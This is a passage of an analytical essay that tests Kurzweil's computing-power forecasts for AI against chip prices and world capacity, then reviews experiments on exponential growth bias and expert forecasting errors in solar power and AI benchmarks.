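| Behaviour at 10 bits per second, requests of 8,000 tokens | 8.2 × 10^10 bits per second | 8 × 10^10 | almost none | start of 2026 |
| The same, requests of 128,000 tokens | 8.2 × 10^10 bits per second | 2 × 10^9 | 41-fold | start of 2030 |
| Thought at 380 words per minute, requests of 8,000 tokens | 4.5 × 10^10 tokens per second | 2 × 10^10 | 2.3-fold | late 2026 |
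| The same, requests of 128,000 tokens | 4.5 × 10^10 tokens per second | 5 × 10^8 | 90-fold | late 2030 |
| Digital workers, compared with the world's workforce | 3.6 billion | 130 million | 28-fold | mid-2029 |

If the other 60% of the world's AI computing could produce as much text per unit of computing power, the first four dates would each be a year earlier.

The last row scales Epoch AI's estimate of 7 million digital workers from OpenAI's chips to all the world's chips, assuming everyone uses them as OpenAI did. Epoch AI's interval was so wide that the threshold could already have been crossed or could be as far off as late 2032.

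The first row is the least demanding, and it is even easier to meet if only sending bits counts. A single 100-gigabit network cable, a common part in data centres, can carry more than the 82 gigabits per second that humankind produces, and data centres have contained many such cables for years. However, carrying bits doesn't involve choosing what to send, which is the part of human behaviour that people find impressive.

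Most of these dates are earlier than 2032, the date for 10^15 FLOP/s. Some of the measures behind the earlier dates count every token a model writes in full, although results on METR's tasks suggest that a model needs more tokens than a person. The others cover only work that models can already do.

### A robust date or an arbitrary threshold

Kurzweil could draw support from the delay rule. Neuroscientists disagree about the computing power of a brain by a factor of ten thousand, yet the forecast dates span only ten years, from 2027 to 2037. That range might be useful to a person choosing a career or a government planning its power supply. On this reading, showing that the brain estimate is ten times too low would hardly change the forecast.

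Computing is growing so fast that the range of dates would be just as narrow for any other target, even if the brain estimate had no connection with intelligence. Machines would match a thousand humankinds only seven and a half years after matching one. At 10^15 FLOP/s per brain, they matched the combined capacity of a city of eight million people some time in 2025. The narrow range is therefore not evidence that anything important happens within it.

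A forecaster who put the species threshold a thousand times too low would see nothing go wrong when machines reached it, whereas someone who puts the boiling point of water 20 degrees too low soon finds out, because the water doesn't boil. AI Impacts objected to Kurzweil's billionfold margin for the Singularity on similar grounds.

*The World's Technological Capacity to Store, Communicate, and Compute Information* (Martin Hilbert and Priscila López, 2011) estimated that the world's general-purpose computers could carry out 6.4 × 10^18 instructions per second in 2007. The paper described this as in the same ballpark as the maximum number of nerve impulses in one human brain, which it put at 10^17 per second, though the computers' figure is 64 times as large. The computers' capacity had grown by 58% a year since 1986. At that rate, it had passed 10^17 around 1998 and 10^15 around 1988.

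Depending on the estimate, all the world's computers together exceeded one human brain in computing power some time between the late 1980s and the late 1990s, but nothing computers did at the time showed it. They were scattered across homes and offices, and nobody had software that could turn them into anything like a mind. Today's data centres are different because they connect many thousands of chips and run models that can do a good deal of human work. But the software makes the difference, and a count of operations doesn't include it.

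Both readings accept the same arithmetic but answer different questions. A reader can use the dates to estimate roughly when there will be a lot of cheap computing without worrying much about the brain. Predicting when machines will be able to replace people requires a threshold at which something observable changes, and the table doesn't include one. The first reading also does little to support Altman's "by the end of 2028", because a ten-year range is far too wide to confirm a date less than three years away.

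A forecaster can avoid some of the confusion by reporting computing per person. At the end of 2025, the world's AI chips had about 2.4 × 10^12 FLOP/s for each living person, or one H100-equivalent for every 410 people. This figure doesn't depend on an estimate of the brain's computing power, so readers can compare it with whichever estimate they prefer.

### Kurzweil's formula and its record

Kurzweil's best-documented prediction concerns what $1,000 can buy. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* gives a formula that he fitted to twentieth-century computers:

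S = 10^(6.00 × (20.40/6.00)^((year − 1900)/100) − 11.00)

S is the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys. For 1900, the exponent is 6.00 − 11.00 = −5, so $1,000 bought one calculation every 10^5 seconds, or a little more than a day. For 2000, the exponent is 20.40 − 11.00 = 9.4, so $1,000 bought about 2.5 billion calculations per second. The exponent's first term grows exponentially, by a factor of 3.4 per century, so the doubling time of S shrinks from about 14 months in 2000 to 11 months in 2023 and eight in 2049. The formula gives 1.1 × 10^16 for 2023 and 1.4 × 10^26 for 2049, in line with the dates Kurzweil chose for $1,000 of computing to match one brain and the human race.

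By 2023, anyone could check the first of these dates. The prices in the next table are Epoch AI's estimates, and the speeds are for $1,000 worth of each chip. Google's chips are cheaper partly because the table uses the price Google paid its supplier. Other customers couldn't buy them at that price.

| Chip and year of price | Price | 16-bit FLOP/s per $1,000 | 8-bit operations per second per $1,000 |
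|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100, 2023 | $30,700 | 3.2 × 10^13 | 6.4 × 10^13 |
| Google TPU v5e, 2023 | $2,700 | 7 × 10^13 | 1.5 × 10^14 |
| Nvidia B200, 2025 | $37,000 | 6.8 × 10^13 | 1.4 × 10^14 |
| Google TPU v6e, 2025 | $4,060 | 2.3 × 10^14 | 4.5 × 10^14 |

At 16-bit precision, $1,000 worth of H100 in 2023 had about 1/330 of the speed that the formula gives for that year. The formula gives the H100's actual speed for 2015, so Kurzweil was eight years too early. At 8-bit precision, the H100 had about 1/170 of the formula's 2023 speed, and the Google chip had less than 1/70.

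The gap has widened since then. For 2026 the formula gives 1.1 × 10^17. At its 2025 price, the B200 falls short of that by a factor of about 1,600 at 16 bits, and the cheaper Google chip by a factor of almost 500. Price changes in 2026 are unlikely to have closed much of the gap, because the cost of renting AI chips rose by about 30% during the year. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective per year, whereas under the formula the computing power that $1,000 buys more than doubles every year.

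Kurzweil's $1,000 was meant to buy a complete computer, and by one estimate a server with eight H100s cost about 38% more than the chips alone. But US prices rose by more than half between 2005 and 2023, so $1,000 in 2005 was worth over $1,500 in 2023. These two corrections nearly cancel out. The comparison already includes Kurzweil's hundredfold saving from neural-network operations, because AI chips are built for neural networks and the low-precision operations in the table are the less demanding kind he had in mind. Dividing by a hundred again would remove most of the shortfall, but it would count the same saving twice.

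In his 2024 book *The Singularity Is Nearer*, Kurzweil appears to have lowered his figure for one brain to 10^14. His prediction for 2023 looks much better against that target. Per $1,000, an H100 came within a factor of about three of it at 16 bits, and Google's chip exceeded it at 8 bits. But his formula reaches 10^14 in late 2016, so if he had used the lower figure in 2005, he would have predicted that $1,000 would buy a brain's worth of computing about seven years earlier than he did, and he would have been wrong. If the lower figure is right, his original brain estimate was too high and his price forecast was too optimistic, and the two errors roughly cancelled out.

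For the human race, the lower figure reduces the target from 10^26 to 10^24 and moves the formula's date from 2049 to 2044. Actual prices suggest a much later date. If $1,000 buys 6.8 × 10^13 FLOP/s and that amount grows by 30% a year, it will take almost 90 years to reach 10^24 and more than a century to reach 10^26.

Kurzweil did better with his forecast that each year's new computing would reach 10^26 calculations per second in the early 2030s. The industry added about 13 million H100-equivalents in 2025, or 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP/s. If annual production doubled every nine months, it would reach 10^26 around 2035, a few years later than he forecast. The price of computing has fallen much more slowly than he expected, but companies have spent more on it. Epoch AI expects spending on AI chips and data centres alone to approach a trillion dollars a year in 2026, a level he assumed for 2030.

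## Exponential growth bias and the experiments behind it

Kurzweil expected many readers to reject his forecasts. In his 2001 essay, he blamed this on an "intuitive linear" view, in which people assume that progress will continue at today's pace. Psychologists have studied this kind of error since the 1970s, and researchers now call it exponential growth bias. People can also underestimate growth for other reasons, some of them good, so a low forecast alone doesn't show that someone has the bias.

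### Interest on interest

Suppose someone invests $1,000 at 7% a year for 30 years. Each year's interest stays in the account and earns interest itself, so the sum grows to

$1,000 × 1.07^30 = $7,612

which is 7.6 times the original. Someone who adds 7% of the original sum, or $70, every year arrives at only $3,100, or 3.1 times the original. The missing $4,500 or so comes from compounding, which means earning interest on earlier interest.

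The economists Victor Stango and Jonathan Zinman defined the bias as "the pervasive tendency to linearize exponential functions when assessing them intuitively". *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases*, a plan for a review of the research, uses their definition. Levy and Tasoff, in *Exponential-Growth Bias and Lifecycle Consumption*, define it more narrowly as underestimating growth because of neglected compounding. If an investment earns the rate i1 in one year and i2 in the next, then

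(1 + i1) × (1 + i2) = 1 + i1 + i2 + i1 × i2

The last term is the interest on interest, and people have the bias in this sense only if they underestimate that term. At 7% for two years, interest on interest is about half a percent of the original sum. After 30 years, it makes up 59% of the balance.

This definition makes it easier to tell the bias apart from other mistakes, such as errors in addition. Levy and Tasoff also asked about accounts into which a saver makes regular payments, and a third of the answers were lower than the sum of the payments. If a saver pays in $100 a month for ten years, an answer below $12,000 is an addition error, whatever the person thinks about interest.

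Other people don't realise that a process is exponential. They may see a few rising numbers and assume some other pattern, even though they could calculate compound interest correctly if someone told them the rate. Still others understand the growth but doubt that it will continue. A person who hears that infections are doubling every three days may expect a lockdown to slow the spread, which would make a low forecast reasonable.

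The same distinctions apply to doubts about the species threshold. At 10^15 FLOP/s per brain, the world's AI chips fell short of it by a factor of 410 at the end of 2025. If computing power doubles every nine months, closing that gap takes six and a half years. Someone who accepted that growth rate but assumed that every year would add only as much as the first would be showing exponential growth bias, and would expect it to take about 270 years. Someone who doubts that the world will supply thousands of gigawatts for chips by 2032 is questioning the growth rate, and experiments on compounding can't show whether they are right.

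### Five numbers for a pollution index

Most later research refers to *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, which the Dutch psychologist Willem Wagenaar and S. D. Sagaria published in 1975. They gave people a pollution index that rose each year, from 3 in 1970 to 7, 20, 55 and then 148 in 1974, and asked for an intuitive estimate of its value in 1979.

The five numbers are powers of the mathematical constant e (about 2.718), rounded to whole numbers, so the index multiplies by about 2.7 each year. At that rate, it reaches e^10, or 22,026, in 1979. Ninety percent of the participants gave an answer below half that number, and about two-thirds gave one below a tenth of it. Graphs made the underestimation worse. Neither an explanation of exponential growth nor everyday experience with growing quantities improved the answers.

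A forecaster could continue the series in several ways:

| Rule | Forecast for 1979 |
|---|---|
| Add the average yearly increase so far (36.25) | 329 |
| Add the latest yearly increase (93) | 613 |
| Extend the simplest polynomial through all five numbers | 4,353 |
| Multiply each year by 7/3, the ratio of the first two numbers | 10,236 |
| Multiply each year by e | 22,026 |

A polynomial is a sum of powers of time, such as its square and cube, each multiplied by a constant. An answer below a tenth of the correct value is below 2,203, so most participants' answers were closer to the forecasts based on addition.

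Wagenaar and Sagaria described the answers with a model that has two parameters. Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, write it for a quantity that starts at κ (kappa) and grows at the rate ρ (rho). After t periods, the quantity is really κ(1 + ρ)^t, but a person believes that it is

b(t) = ακ(1 + ρ)^(βt)

If α and β are both 1, the belief is correct. A β below 1 means the person accounts for only part of the exponent. An α above 1 means they partly compensate by giving larger numbers in general.

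Timmers and Wagenaar's *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* uses a slightly different version of the model, in which α multiplies the answer at every step. An α of 1.1 therefore raises a five-year forecast by 61%, whereas in Schonger and Sele's version it raises any forecast by 10%. Timmers and Wagenaar report that in the 1975 experiment, β was about 0.20 for most people who saw numbers and 0.04 for most who saw graphs. A person with a β of 0.20 and an α of 1 forecasts as if the pollution index grew by 22% a year instead of 172%, and so expects it to reach only about 400 in 1979.

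### Weaknesses in the design

Participants couldn't tell from the series which rule they should continue. The psychologist G. V. Jones suggested in 1977 that people might be fitting a polynomial to the numbers. The simplest polynomial through the series matches all five numbers exactly, while the exponential matches them only after rounding. Someone who extended the polynomial perfectly would answer 4,353 and count among the 90% who gave less than half of the correct value. At least some of the errors may therefore have come from choosing a different curve rather than from neglecting compounding.

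Rounding makes the rule harder to find. The yearly ratios are 2.33, 2.86, 2.75 and 2.69, so a careful reader could conclude that growth has begun to slow. A small error in the ratio also grows large over five years. Anyone who multiplies by less than 2.37 each year, instead of e (about 2.72), ends up with less than half the correct value despite compounding correctly.

However, rounding can't explain the lowest answers. To get below a tenth of the correct value, a person would have to multiply by less than 1.72, well below every ratio in the series. The polynomial doesn't explain them either, because it gives about twice as much.

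The experiment also measured intuition, whereas people who make important forecasts usually have time and a calculator. In their follow-up experiment, Timmers and Wagenaar gave students 30 seconds per problem and told them not to use formal mathematics. Large errors under these conditions don't mean that an engineer will make the same mistake in a report.

### Experiments that state the growth rate

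In March 2020, early in the Covid-19 pandemic, Schonger and Sele told 116 students, mostly at universities in Zurich, that 974 people had caught a disease and that the number was growing by 26% a day, so the students didn't have to guess the growth rule. The correct number after 30 days is about a million, but the median answer was 15,000, and 90% of the students answered too low. At 9% a day, the correct number is about 13,000. The median answer was 5,000, and 65% answered too low.

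Adding 26% of the original 974 cases each day would give about 8,600, and adding 9% would give about 3,600. Both medians were slightly above these figures. Raising the rate from 9% to 26% makes the correct answer 77 times as large, but the median only tripled. These students didn't have to work out the growth rate from a series of rounded numbers, so neither Jones's objection nor the rounding problem applies.

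Schonger and Sele still asked for intuitive answers without a calculator, and they paid every student the same. Levy and Tasoff asked a representative sample of Americans to compare the value of financial assets, and paid them for accuracy. The participants answered online and could use a calculator or ask a friend. Even so, about a third ignored compounding completely, and 96% underestimated it to some extent.

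Researchers can also avoid doubts about whether growth will continue by asking about the past. In *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (2020), Lammers, Crusius and Gast asked Americans to guess the number of coronavirus cases on each of the five days from 17 to 21 March. The average guesses rose almost in a straight line. They were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and participants underestimated the growth over the period by 45.7% on average. The participants can't have been allowing for future lockdowns, but they may not have followed the figures closely, and someone who didn't know how fast cases had risen could guess a straight-line increase without neglecting compounding.

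Together, these experiments are stronger evidence for the bias than Wagenaar and Sagaria's study alone. Levy and Tasoff's result is the most convincing, because their participants knew the rates, could use any tool and earned more for accurate answers.

### Levy and Tasoff's model

Levy and Tasoff found that Wagenaar and Sagaria's model fits questions about interest badly. With an α of 1 and a β of 0.20, it implies that someone who invests $1,000 at 7% expects to have about $1,014 after one year. But no interest has compounded by then, and three-quarters of Levy and Tasoff's participants answered a one-period question exactly right. The model also implies that the person would expect only $1,500 after 30 years, about half of what simple interest would give.

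Their own model has one parameter, which they also call α, though it has a different meaning. It measures how accurately a person perceives compounding, from 0 for someone who ignores it to 1 for someone who perceives it correctly. For a constant interest rate i over T years, the person believes that one dollar grows to

(1 + αi)^T + (1 − α) × i × T

In the formula, a fraction α of the interest compounds and the rest earns nothing further. With one year to go, it gives 1 + i for any α, so it is consistent with people getting that easy question right.

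The median α in the sample was 0.6. At 7% for 30 years, this α gives

1.042^30 + 0.4 × 0.07 × 30 = 3.44 + 0.84 = 4.28

so the median person would expect $1,000 to grow to about $4,300, when it really grows to $7,600.

Schonger and Sele describe this model as a weighted average of the correct answer and simple addition, but that is a different formula. With an α of 0.6, the average would be about 5.8 times the original sum. The difference grows over time because a biased person's estimate eventually grows at the lower rate αi in Levy and Tasoff's model, but at the true rate i in the weighted average.

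The model also predicts mistakes when rates change or are negative. A gain of 10% followed by a loss of 10% leaves 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99 of the original sum, but someone who only adds the percentages expects to break even. If an asset loses 10% of its value every year for ten years, the same person expects it to be worthless, although about 35% of its value is left. Levy and Tasoff found both kinds of mistake in their data.

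In the model, the size of the error depends on how often the stated rate applies. Growth of 1% a day for a year multiplies a quantity by almost 38, but adding the percentages gives a factor of only 4.65. If the same growth is stated as about 3,700% a year, there is only one period, so there is no compounding to neglect. Two people with the same α can therefore make very different forecasts of the same growth if one is told the daily rate and the other the annual rate.

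Levy and Tasoff found no correlation between α and education or age, and *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases* reports that even people with advanced training in mathematics show the bias. Levy and Tasoff also found that people who perceived compounding correctly had saved 55% to 90% more than those who ignored it, even after allowing for income, education and age. This is only a correlation, and people who care more about money might both save more and learn how interest works.

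### Falling series

A growing quantity can also be expressed as a falling one, such as land per person instead of population. Timmers and Wagenaar suspected that people would find the falling quantity easier to judge. In one of their examples, a rising index starts at 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148, and a falling one starts at 22,026, 8,103, 2,981, 1,097 and 403. After the same number of further years, the rising index reaches 22,026 and the falling one reaches 3. Many people find the forecast for the falling index much easier to believe.

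To test the idea, they showed 35 students in Utrecht 21 falling series. Some of the students predicted the value five years after the last number, and the best quarter of them were about right. The middle half still underestimated the change, but generally by less than people had in the 1975 experiment. The worst quarter gained nothing from seeing falling series, and their β was still around 0.20. Based on the fitted parameters, the median student's forecast for a series falling by 39% a year would be about twice the correct value. For a series rising by 65% a year, which is the same change in reverse, someone with a β of 0.20 and an α of 1 would forecast about a seventh of the correct value.

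Other students saw the same falling series and estimated when each would reach a certain level. The correct date was always 1980. The third-quartile answers were between 1980 and 1982, meaning that three-quarters of the answers were no later than that. This is encouraging for anyone forecasting when a quantity will cross a threshold, but Timmers and Wagenaar didn't ask for dates with rising series.

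They also showed 27 students pairs of curves, one rising and one falling, that would reach the edge of the graph at the same point, and asked which would get there first. In 67% of the answers, the students chose the curve that changed fast at first and then levelled off over the one that started slowly and accelerated. The preference was strong for sharply bent curves and absent for the most gently bent ones.

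### More numbers, worse forecasts

If people fit a polynomial to a series, as Jones suggested, more numbers should help them, because a polynomial with more terms can follow an exponential further. *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data* reports a test of this by Wagenaar and Timmers in 1978 with 128 psychology students in Leiden. They presented the same rise from 3 to 148 as three numbers (3, 20, 148), five numbers or seven (3, 5, 10, 20, 39, 76, 148). The correct forecast was about 8,100 in each case. The best polynomial gives 737 for three numbers, 2,625 for five and 4,035 for seven.

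The students did the opposite, giving forecasts roughly three times as high with three numbers as with seven. Wagenaar and Timmers fitted lines to the results for series that grew at different speeds. For the slowest series, these lines give forecasts of about 780, 440 and 320. Only the forecast for three numbers is close to what a polynomial would predict.

Wagenaar and Timmers thought that people judge growth by the differences between neighbouring numbers, which are smaller when there are more numbers in between. The fitted β was close to zero in all three groups, meaning that the students in effect multiplied the last number they saw by a factor that hardly depended on how fast the series had been growing. That factor was nearly eight for students who saw three numbers and about two for those who saw five or seven.

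The early part of exponential growth gives little indication of what follows. In one riddle, duckweed doubles in area every day and covers a whole pond on day 30. It covers half the pond on day 29, an eighth on day 27 and only about a thousandth on day 20, when a passer-by might not notice it. In *Exponentially counterintuitive*, Kucharski gives a similar example with a drop of water that doubles in size every minute. It would fill Wembley Stadium in 46 minutes, but after 36 minutes the stadium would be only about 0.1% full.

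Wagenaar and Timmers used the pond in three experiments published in 1979. They showed the duckweed growing without giving numbers, so people couldn't go wrong by misreading a table. People still underestimated the growth, and they again did worse when they saw more stages. According to *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* (Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues, 2021), the experiments showed that people do extrapolate exponentially, but with too small an exponent.

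### Mistaking one curve for another

The shape of a graph can mislead people even when they take compounding into account. In *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022) asked 521 people to extend scatterplots, some linear and some exponential. People extended the linear ones accurately and with little bias. When the exponential points were scattered around the curve, people sometimes treated them as following a quadratic curve, which grows with the square of time.

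The two curves can look alike over a short stretch. Suppose a quantity doubles every year, from 1 at the start to 16 after four years. The quadratic curve that passes through the same values at the start, after two years and after four is

1 − 0.75t + 1.125t²

The quadratic gives about 1.4 after one year, when the true value is 2, and about 8.9 after three years, when it is 8. A little noise would hide these differences. After eight years, however, the quadratic gives 67 and the true value is 256. Someone who chose the quadratic would make an estimate that was far too low, but they wouldn't be thinking linearly, because they would have expected growth to speed up.

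Hutzler and colleagues found that a graph's scale also affects people's estimates. In April 2020, they showed 122 volunteers the first 20 days of imaginary epidemics and asked them to estimate the number of cases on day 30. The vertical axis went up to 1,000 on some graphs, which suited the data, and to 10,000 on others, as if to compare the outbreak with a more advanced one. The larger scale kept the whole curve in the bottom tenth of the graph. On ordinary, evenly spaced axes, people underestimated the three fastest-growing epidemics more when the axis went up to 10,000. Both kinds of graph showed the same data, so part of the error came from how steep the curve looked.

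The growth rates in these epidemics also fell each day, to imitate the real pandemic, so participants were extending curves that were only approximately exponential. Hutzler and colleagues thought this made the task easier, because people tend to assume too small an exponent.

### Why people underestimate growth

The simplest explanation is that people think linearly. This accounts well for errors people make when they know the growth rate and have to calculate a total, as with Levy and Tasoff's participants who ignored compounding completely. McKenzie and Liersch also found, in *Misunderstanding Savings Growth* (2011), that most people expected savings to grow linearly over 40 years. *Is my visualization better than yours?* gives the same explanation, describing people as expecting infections to rise by a constant number each period.

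Linear thinking explains the experiments with series of numbers less well. The people Wagenaar and Sagaria asked to extend a rising series year by year applied the same multiplier at every step, whereas a linear thinker would have added the same amount. A linear thinker would also guess too low for a falling series. The last step in the falling example above was from 1,097 to 403, and repeating that drop would take the index below zero. The students Timmers and Wagenaar tested guessed too high for falling series.

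Levy and Tasoff's participants, by contrast, overestimated how much falling assets would lose, probably because the tasks were different. People who are told that an asset loses 10% a year can add up the percentages, but people who see only a list of shrinking numbers have to estimate the rate themselves.

Anchoring may better explain the results for series. People who anchor start from a number they have seen and adjust it too little. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman gave people a few seconds to estimate 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 × 6 × 7 × 8, and the median guess was 512. With the numbers in descending order, the median was 2,250. The correct answer is 40,320. Wagenaar and Timmers's finding that people multiply the last number by a roughly constant factor fits this pattern well. In a falling series, the numbers already shown cover most of the distance to the answer, so even people who adjust too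 little can't be very far off.

Timmers and Wagenaar preferred to explain the improvement by the difficulty of the task. The correct answer to a rising series is so far beyond the numbers shown that nearly everyone fails, just as nearly everyone would fail to lift 1,000 kilograms. A 100-kilogram weight can be used to tell strong people from weak ones. With rising series, β was about the same for everyone, and people differed mainly in how willing they were to give large numbers. With falling series, β varied from about 0.2 to 0.9, which suggests that some people perceive growth much better than others once the task is feasible.

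Anchoring explains why the errors are mostly too low, because every number a person has seen in a rising series is smaller than the answer. Difficulty is compatible with this explanation but isn't enough by itself, since a very hard question could just as well produce guesses that are too high. When people look at graphs, misreading the curve as a quadratic also leads to low answers.

The origin of the tendency is less clear. Kucharski points out that people deal mostly with linear processes in everyday life. A cook who makes twice as many pancakes needs twice as much flour, and someone who walks for twice as long gets twice as far. Linear thinking may be partly learned. In a 2008 study in Science, Dehaene and colleagues asked members of the Mundurucu, an indigenous people of the Amazon with little formal schooling, to place numbers on a line. They tended to space them by ratio, as on a logarithmic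 scale, whereas American adults spaced them evenly. The task didn't involve growth, however, so it doesn't show that the Mundurucu would forecast an epidemic any better.

These explanations also make it doubtful that each person has one fixed amount of bias that applies to all exponential growth. Levy and Tasoff noted considerable error in their measurements of α, even with ten questions per person. An α estimated from questions about savings accounts may be a poor predictor of how the same person would extend a graph of chip sales, because extending the graph also requires judging the shape of the curve and whether it will continue.

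### Whether people know that they underestimate it

In a laboratory experiment published in 2017, Levy and Tasoff found that people overestimated how well they could answer questions about exponential growth. They were also too confident that they could find the answers with a spreadsheet. This overconfidence may explain why people don't use a calculator or ask an expert when they easily could, as probably happened in the American sample, where anyone could have used a calculator.

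Hutzler and colleagues also say people are overconfident in their poor judgments of exponential growth, but they cite the 2017 experiment for this and didn't measure confidence themselves. Their paper therefore adds evidence that people underestimate this growth, but not that they are overconfident.

Knowing about the bias in general doesn't seem to prevent it. Schonger and Sele asked their students how most other participants had answered the question about 26% daily growth. Of those who had seen the growth rate, 83% thought most others had answered too low, yet 90% of the same group had done so themselves. The experiment's earlier report, *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, concluded that awareness of the bias doesn't protect people from it. Schonger and Sele didn't ask the students to judge their own answers, so some may have thought they were exceptions,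 while others may have known their answers were too low but not how much to add.

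## Whether experts underestimate growing technologies

Kurzweil thought that professional forecasters make the same mistake as the students and savers in experiments. In his 2001 essay, he wrote that even sophisticated commentators extrapolate the current pace of change over the next ten or a hundred years. If he was right, expert doubts about the species threshold might deserve little weight. Experts have badly underestimated several technologies, most famously solar power. But they have overestimated others, and we can't tell from a wrong forecast whether the forecaster neglected compounding or made some other mistake.

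### The "intuitive linear view"

Kurzweil argued that people hold the intuitive linear view because a short stretch of an exponential curve looks like a straight line and because recent years dominate their memories. He contrasted this with a "historical exponential view", in which the pace of change keeps rising. He estimated that the overall rate of technical progress doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century would see about 20,000 years of progress at the 2000 rate.

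Kurzweil applied this to a Nobel Prize winner's prediction, made on a panel, that self-replicating machines built from molecules were a hundred years away. Kurzweil agreed that this was right at the current rate of progress, and concluded that the machines would arrive in 25 calendar years. (If the rate doubles every decade, a century's worth of progress takes about 30 years rather than 25.) A quarter of a century after the essay, nobody has built such machines.

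His case against the doubters has three steps:

1. People underestimate exponential growth.
2. Technology grows exponentially.
3. Doubts about forecasts of rapid progress therefore come from bias.

The experiments on exponential growth bias support the first step, but their participants only had to apply a growth rate or continue a series, whereas a forecaster has to judge whether the growth will continue. A spreadsheet compounds growth correctly, but intuition can still distort the forecast if the forecaster enters a rate of 10% instead of 40% because the result of 40% looks absurd.

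*The Singularity Is Near* gives the example of biochemists in 1990, who had just spent a year transcribing one ten-thousandth of the human genome. Some doubted that anyone could finish the job in fifteen years. At a constant rate, it would have taken 10,000 years. By Kurzweil's account they expected it to take a century or more, and finishing in a century would require yearly output to grow by about 7% a year. Researchers essentially finished in 2003, as if output had doubled every year. So the biochemists had allowed for a great deal of acceleration but still underestimated it.

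Kurzweil had a separate name for this, "scientist's pessimism". He thought researchers are so immersed in today's difficulties that they overlook the better tools they will have later. Someone can make that mistake even if they calculate compound growth correctly.

The claim that technology grows exponentially is much too broad. Way, Ives and colleagues (2021) write in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* that the costs of the vast majority of technologies stay roughly constant after inflation. A minority, including transistors, optical fibres and solar panels, get cheaper by a few percent to more than 50% a year. Solar and nuclear power both came into practical use in the late 1950s. The cost of a watt of solar capacity fell from $256 in 1956 (about $1,910 in 2013 dollars) to 82 cents in 2013, while nuclear electricity has generally become two or three times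 as expensive.

*Review of Kurzweil, 'The Singularity is Near'* accuses Kurzweil of picking examples that suit him. Readers who commented on the review listed technologies that had stalled, including skyscraper construction, drug discovery and fast aircraft. The speed record for crewed aircraft dated from 1976, and Concorde and the Blackbird spy plane had both retired without a faster successor. Another reader answered that cars had become far safer even though they weren't getting faster. Whether a technology seems to be progressing depends on the measure, and a writer who chooses the measure afterwards can usually find one that is rising.

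But Kurzweil's forecast for computers doesn't depend on every technology growing exponentially. Computing has a long record of exponential growth, and Way and colleagues found that once a technology has a track record, its rate of improvement seldom changes abruptly. On this point, there is less reason to doubt the species threshold than to doubt molecular machines.

The last step of the argument is the weakest, because explaining why someone doubts a claim doesn't show that the claim is true. People with a strong bias would reject both good and bad exponential forecasts. Suppose that 80% of readers would reject an accurate forecast and 90% would reject an inaccurate one. Learning that a reader rejects the forecast should then multiply the odds that the forecast is accurate by 0.8/0.9, or about 0.89. The reader's doubt is very weak evidence against the forecast, and the bias can't turn it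 into evidence in favour. By the same reasoning, Kurzweil's hope of living long enough to benefit from the Singularity isn't evidence that he is wrong.

He can still show that a feeling of absurdity is a poor objection. The predicted date follows from today's stock of computing, a doubling time of nine months and an estimate for the brain, so a doubter has to say which of these is wrong, or deny that equal operations mean equal capacity.

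### Solar power

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, describes possible futures in its annual World Energy Outlook. Unearthed's *Why does the IEA keep getting renewables wrong?* (2017), an article on a news site of the campaign group Greenpeace, looked up the 2015 projections in the outlooks from 2002 to 2010. They projected that the world would add 1 to 5 gigawatts of solar capacity that year, but it added 50.

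Later outlooks were higher but still too low. *‘Profound shifts’ underway in energy system, says IEA World Energy Outlook* (Evans, 2019) reports that the agency had raised its figures for solar growth in each edition, but yearly additions in the main scenario of 2019 stayed below 140 gigawatts until 2040. *Solar power keeps beating expectations* (Canary Media, 2024) reports an estimate by the think tank Ember that the world would add 593 gigawatts in 2024 alone.

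Projections of solar costs also underestimated progress. Way and colleagues examined 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar systems would fall between 2010 and 2020, made with the large models that economists use for climate policy. The average projected fall was 2.6% a year, and none reached 6%, but the cost actually fell 15% a year. Over ten years, the average projection would leave 77% of the original cost and the steepest a little more than half, while the actual trend left about 20%.

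Enthusiasts also underestimated how far the cost of solar power would fall. In 2011, the technology writer Ramez Naam published one of the most optimistic forecasts. When he checked it nine years later in *Solar's Future is Insanely Cheap* (Naam 2020), solar power cost less than half of what he had expected and less than a quarter of what the IEA had expected in 2010.

The agency rejects the criticism. An explanatory page for the IEA's *World Energy Outlook 2020* (2020) states that the outlook "is not, and has never been, a forecast". Its main scenario shows what would follow from policies that governments have already adopted or announced. Governments then introduced new policies, above all in China, where support for solar became much stronger after 2007. One of the agency's modellers, whom Evans quotes, added that renewables outside China were behind the equivalent 2009 scenario.

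This is a fair defence of a scenario that deliberately leaves out future policies. But such a scenario doesn't help readers who want to know what will happen, and many treat the scenarios as predictions anyway. In 2025, headlines said that oil and gas use would keep rising until 2050. Sustainability by Numbers' *Will oil and gas consumption keep rising through 2050?* (2025) traced them to a single scenario that the agency had explicitly said was not a forecast.

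The defence also doesn't cover the agency's shorter-term reports, which do contain forecasts. Carbon Brief's *‘Exceptional new normal’* reports that the IEA raised its forecast for wind and solar growth by a quarter in 2021. Gabbatiss (2022), in *IEA’s renewables forecast grows 76% in two years after ‘largest ever’ revision*, calculated that by the end of 2022 the agency expected 76% more growth in renewables than it had two years earlier. The agency again cited new policies as the reason. Ember's figure of 593 gigawatts for 2024 was 200 gigawatts more than the IEA had predicted at the start of that year.

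Solar power's growth has also been overestimated. In 2011, Kurzweil said that solar would power the world in 16 years, after eight doublings of two years each. By 2024 it supplied about 7% of the world's electricity, and a smaller share of its energy. Capacity has been doubling about every three years, according to The Conversation's *When it comes to power solar is about to leave nuclear*. Kurzweil understood compounding, but he used too short a doubling time. At three years each, eight doublings take about 24 years instead of 16.

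### Forecasts of AI

The Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, reported in 2026 that its median expert seemed to be substantially underestimating progress. On LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a set of difficult problems from programming contests, the median forecast for the best AI score was 14%, but a model reached 33%. The comparison isn't exact, because the benchmark's maintainers keep adding problems and the model may have faced a different set from the one the experts had in mind.

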